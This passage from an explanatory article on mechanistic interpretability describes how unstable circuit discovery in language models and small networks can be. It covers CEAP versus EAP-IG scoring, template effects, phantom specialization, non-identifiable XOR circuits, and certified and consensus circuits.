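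The search settings had an even larger effect. For the instruction-trained Llama on the greater-than task, the researchers compared seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of corruption. Six of them gave circuits with an error of about 20%. Yet one of those six circuits shared only 3 edges with the median circuit of all seven, out of 35 edges in the two combined.

In GPT-2 small, varying many settings at once produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared in a circuit, and just 7 appeared in more than 80% of them. The searches therefore all left out the same large majority of edges, and only a very small core of edges appeared consistently.

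The result also depends on how a researcher corrupts the prompt. Some searches add random noise to the clean prompt's embeddings instead of using a second prompt. Increasing the noise made different edges important. But changing the amount of noise also changes what the search measures, because an edge that handles small disturbances may not be the one that handles large ones.

A claim to have found "the" circuit from one dataset and one set of settings is therefore based on only one of a wide range of possible results. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, a standard that GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects would not meet.

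### A more careful way to score edges

Some of this variation may come from the scoring formula. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a replacement for EAP-IG called CEAP, for conductance-based edge attribution patching. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. If a_k is one of the numbers an edge carries at step k and g_k is the gradient there, the two scores are

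EAP-IG = (a_K − a_0) × average of g_k

CEAP = Σ g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the number actually moves during that step.

In an example adapted from the paper's proof, the input moves in three steps, and two edges, A and B, contribute separately to the output.

| | Movement in each step | Gradient in each step | True effect | CEAP score | EAP-IG score |
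|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Edge B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Edge A moves furthest in the middle step, when the output doesn't respond to it at all. EAP-IG still credits A for that movement and ranks it above B. With room for only one edge, EAP-IG would keep the wrong one. (The paper's own EAP-IG scores for this example are three times as large because of a missing factor, but the ranking is the same.)

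Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions like these. In real networks, the contributions are less cleanly separated. Removing edges also changes the path that the remaining activations take, so the scores no longer exactly match what happens in the finished circuit.

To test stability, they took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, found a circuit for each sample and compared the circuits in pairs. They did this for four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. They report that CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as or more than EAP-IG's. They plot the comparison for each template and circuit size but give no overall figure for the improvement.

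The theorem alone doesn't explain the gain. Even a score that ranks edges perfectly on every sample can vary a lot between samples, because the true effects vary. The researchers believe EAP-IG behaves like a noisy version of CEAP, which would explain the difference.

CEAP's circuits reproduced the model's behavior about as well as EAP-IG's, so the extra stability didn't come from settling on irrelevant edges. The researchers measured this with *unfaithfulness*:

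unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's preference) / (change in the model's preference)|

Here "change" means the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and 0 is the best score. The measure can mislead for a single prompt. If the model's preference changes by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.3, unfaithfulness is 0.4. If the model's changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap is still 0.2, but unfaithfulness is 20. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually came from prompts on which the model had almost no preference. An unstable faithfulness score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the circuit is failing.

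### One task, several templates

A better scoring formula can't remove variation that comes from mixing different kinds of prompt. Researchers usually generate prompts from templates, with blanks for the nouns and verbs. Suppose edge A scores 0.2 on one template and 0 on another, while edge B has the reverse. If 50.5% of the prompts use the first template, the averages are 0.101 for A and 0.099 for B, and neither average describes what the model does on any prompt. A slightly different mix can reverse their order, even though neither edge's role has changed.

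Wu and colleagues found evidence that models treat templates differently. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied with the template on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

In one case, they tested whether a circuit from one template worked on another. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the prompt about teachers, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With that prompt's own circuit, the difference was 0.07. With the circuit from the prompt about senators, the wrong form was more probable by 0.22. The swap did much less harm in the other direction, where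 the correct form's lead fell from 0.34 to 0.26.

The researchers therefore recommend a separate search for each template. They also doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task such as subject–verb agreement, because people can express it in unlimited ways. On this view, a claim about "the" agreement circuit should name the templates it covers.

They also checked whether models trained to have very few non-zero weights would use one circuit for all templates, since these models have smaller circuits. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 as the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But sparse weights didn't solve the problem, because overlap between circuits for different tasks rose too, and an ordinary model of the same design scored 0.37.

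### Different circuits, same computation

Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that a model uses different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task whose logic never changes. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. It should respond with the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture that followed natural frequencies.

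The circuits came from a search method called ACDC, which starts with the whole graph and removes edges one by one. It drops an edge if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a set amount. Running it on five Pythia models, with three fresh sets of prompts for each of the five conditions, gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialized. Two circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers took the edges found in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. If the added edges were specialized, they should have helped mainly on their own band. The table shows the accuracy they added, in percentage points.

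| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The "rare word" edges helped with common words almost as much as with rare ones. Most of them did not reappear when the researchers repeated the search with new words from the same band. Still, circuits from one set of prompts reached 99% to 102% of the original accuracy on another set from the same band.

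Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*. They attribute it to the network having several interchangeable routes. Small differences in the prompts change which route the search selects, much like the swap between 0.101 and 0.099.

Other tests support this reading. The researchers replaced the model's internal activations for one prompt with those from a prompt in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, and replacements from the same band did almost no better. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two different rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. The same pipeline detected differences in both the circuits and their function in these transformers, which makes it less likely that the main result came from tests too weak to detect a real difference.

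The own-band advantage was small but statistically significant, and the evidence for dismissing it is less convincing. The researchers attribute it to how they disabled edges, because it disappeared when they set the disabled edges to zero. But that method left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so there was little to compare. When they used average values instead, the advantage was not significant in any model, but in Pythia-410M it was 6.8 points, compared with 1.6 in the table. They also didn't test whether the specialization lies in particular word positions or in features inside a component.

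Many circuit evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit, including connections the search rejected. This looser test can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, and it hides differences between circuits. For Pythia-1.4B, it raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all five conditions by 85 percentage points.

This study and the one on templates made different changes to the prompt, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Replacing common words with rare ones keeps the prompt's structure, whereas a new template can change the grammar the model must process. The evidence also differs in strength. Wu and colleagues infer different mechanisms mainly from low overlap, with one detailed case of failed transfer as support. Testing transfer between all the templates would show how often different circuits perform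 different computations.

Low overlap with a circuit reported in an earlier study isn't enough to refute that study or to claim a new mechanism. Either claim requires running each circuit on the prompts used for the other.

### Many correct answers in one small network

More data and exact scores would reduce the noise in a circuit search, but several circuits might still meet the criteria equally well, in which case the circuit is not identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in networks small enough to check every possibility.

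One of their networks computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers enumerated every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to interpret each perfect circuit as a set of logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron can be read as OR if the activations are divided at 0.5, or as AND if they are divided at 1.5. Both readings are valid if the rest of the circuit fits them.

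Starting from the algorithm instead of the circuit didn't identify a single explanation either. The researchers wrote down two ways to compute XOR from simpler gates, then searched the network for places that behaved like each gate when they changed the values there. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 different placements in total.

When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

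These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. A circuit only had to give the right answers, so two valid circuits could differ by just a few unnecessary edges. However, the researchers note that even choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out. The networks are also tiny compared with language models, and nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits to see whether the same thing happens.

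Even so, a perfect score in these networks showed that a circuit reproduced the behavior, but not that it was the only one that did. Claiming to have found "the" circuit requires another criterion that rules out the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

### Voting on what belongs in a circuit

If a single search is unreliable, a researcher can run many searches and keep what they agree on. *Certified Circuits* (February 2026) turns this idea into a guarantee for circuits of neurons in image classifiers:

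1. Draw many random subsamples of the dataset that represents the concept.
2. Run the same discovery method on each subsample.
3. Count how often each neuron appears in the resulting circuits.
4. Include a neuron if the vote is clearly in favor, exclude it if the vote is clearly against, and abstain if the vote is too close.
5. Calculate how many edits to the dataset each clear verdict is certain to survive.

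In a simplified version of the argument for this guarantee, each subsample includes each example with probability 10%, and someone replaces three examples in the dataset. The chance that a subsample contains none of those three is 0.9³, or 72.9%. In these cases the search runs on the same data as before and returns the same circuit. The replacement can therefore affect at most 27.1% of the votes. A neuron that appeared in 90% of the circuits will still appear in at least 62.9% and keep its majority. One that appeared in 70% could fall to 42.9%, so the method would have to abstain.

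The result doesn't depend on how the discovery method works or which examples someone replaces. Researchers can only run a limited number of searches, so the vote shares are estimates, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Smaller subsamples make the guarantee stronger but give each search less data.

*Certified Circuits* reports up to 91% higher accuracy with 45% fewer neurons than baseline circuits found without certification. The tests used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and other image sets that differ from it. The 91% figure is the best case, so the typical gain is smaller. The result suggests that many of the neurons with unclear votes had been lowering accuracy.

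The guarantee covers edits to the dataset, not noise in the activations. Rounding every activation to half precision or retraining the network changes every example at once, which exceeds any limit on the number of edited examples, however small the changes. The guarantee also doesn't show that a circuit is correct, because a discovery method with a consistent bias will make the same mistake on every subsample.

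*CIRCUS* (2026) also looks for a consensus but keeps the data fixed. It prunes one attribution graph with many settings and records how often each edge survives. The consensus circuit contains the edges that survive every time. This addresses the analyst's choice of cutoff, which Certified Circuits does not address. Because every pruning reuses the same scores, the method takes little extra computation, but it can't show whether new data would produce different scores. It also offers no guarantee.

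Keeping only the edges that every search finds can also remove connections the network needs. Suppose information can travel along either of two edges, and each search picks one of them at random. Neither edge appears every time, so requiring unanimity drops both and cuts the route. The copying experiments show the same pattern. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while edges shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. When edges can replace each other, a majority vote may therefore be better than unanimity, but either kind of consensus circuit still needs testing on the task.

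### Stability as a property of the model

"Circuit stability" can also mean how consistently a model relies on the same circuit across the subtasks of a larger task. For addition, the subtasks could be adding two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Sun (2025) uses the term this way in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* and reports that this consistency predicts how well a model generalizes. A model that uses one procedure for numbers of every length is more likely to correctly add numbers of lengths not seen in training than a model that uses a separate procedure for each length.

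A circuit that changes between subtasks can be a correct finding about the model, whereas one that changes in a bootstrap test is a sign of an unreliable search. The two are easy to confuse, because a noisy search will find different circuits for two subtasks even if the model treats them identically. Repeating the search on new samples of the same subtask shows how much circuits vary from noise alone. Only larger differences between subtasks suggest that the model itself is inconsistent, and the copying experiments show that even those may not reflect different computations.

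Researchers have also shown that they can deliberately change how a vision model's visual circuits look by altering its weights, while maintaining its performance.
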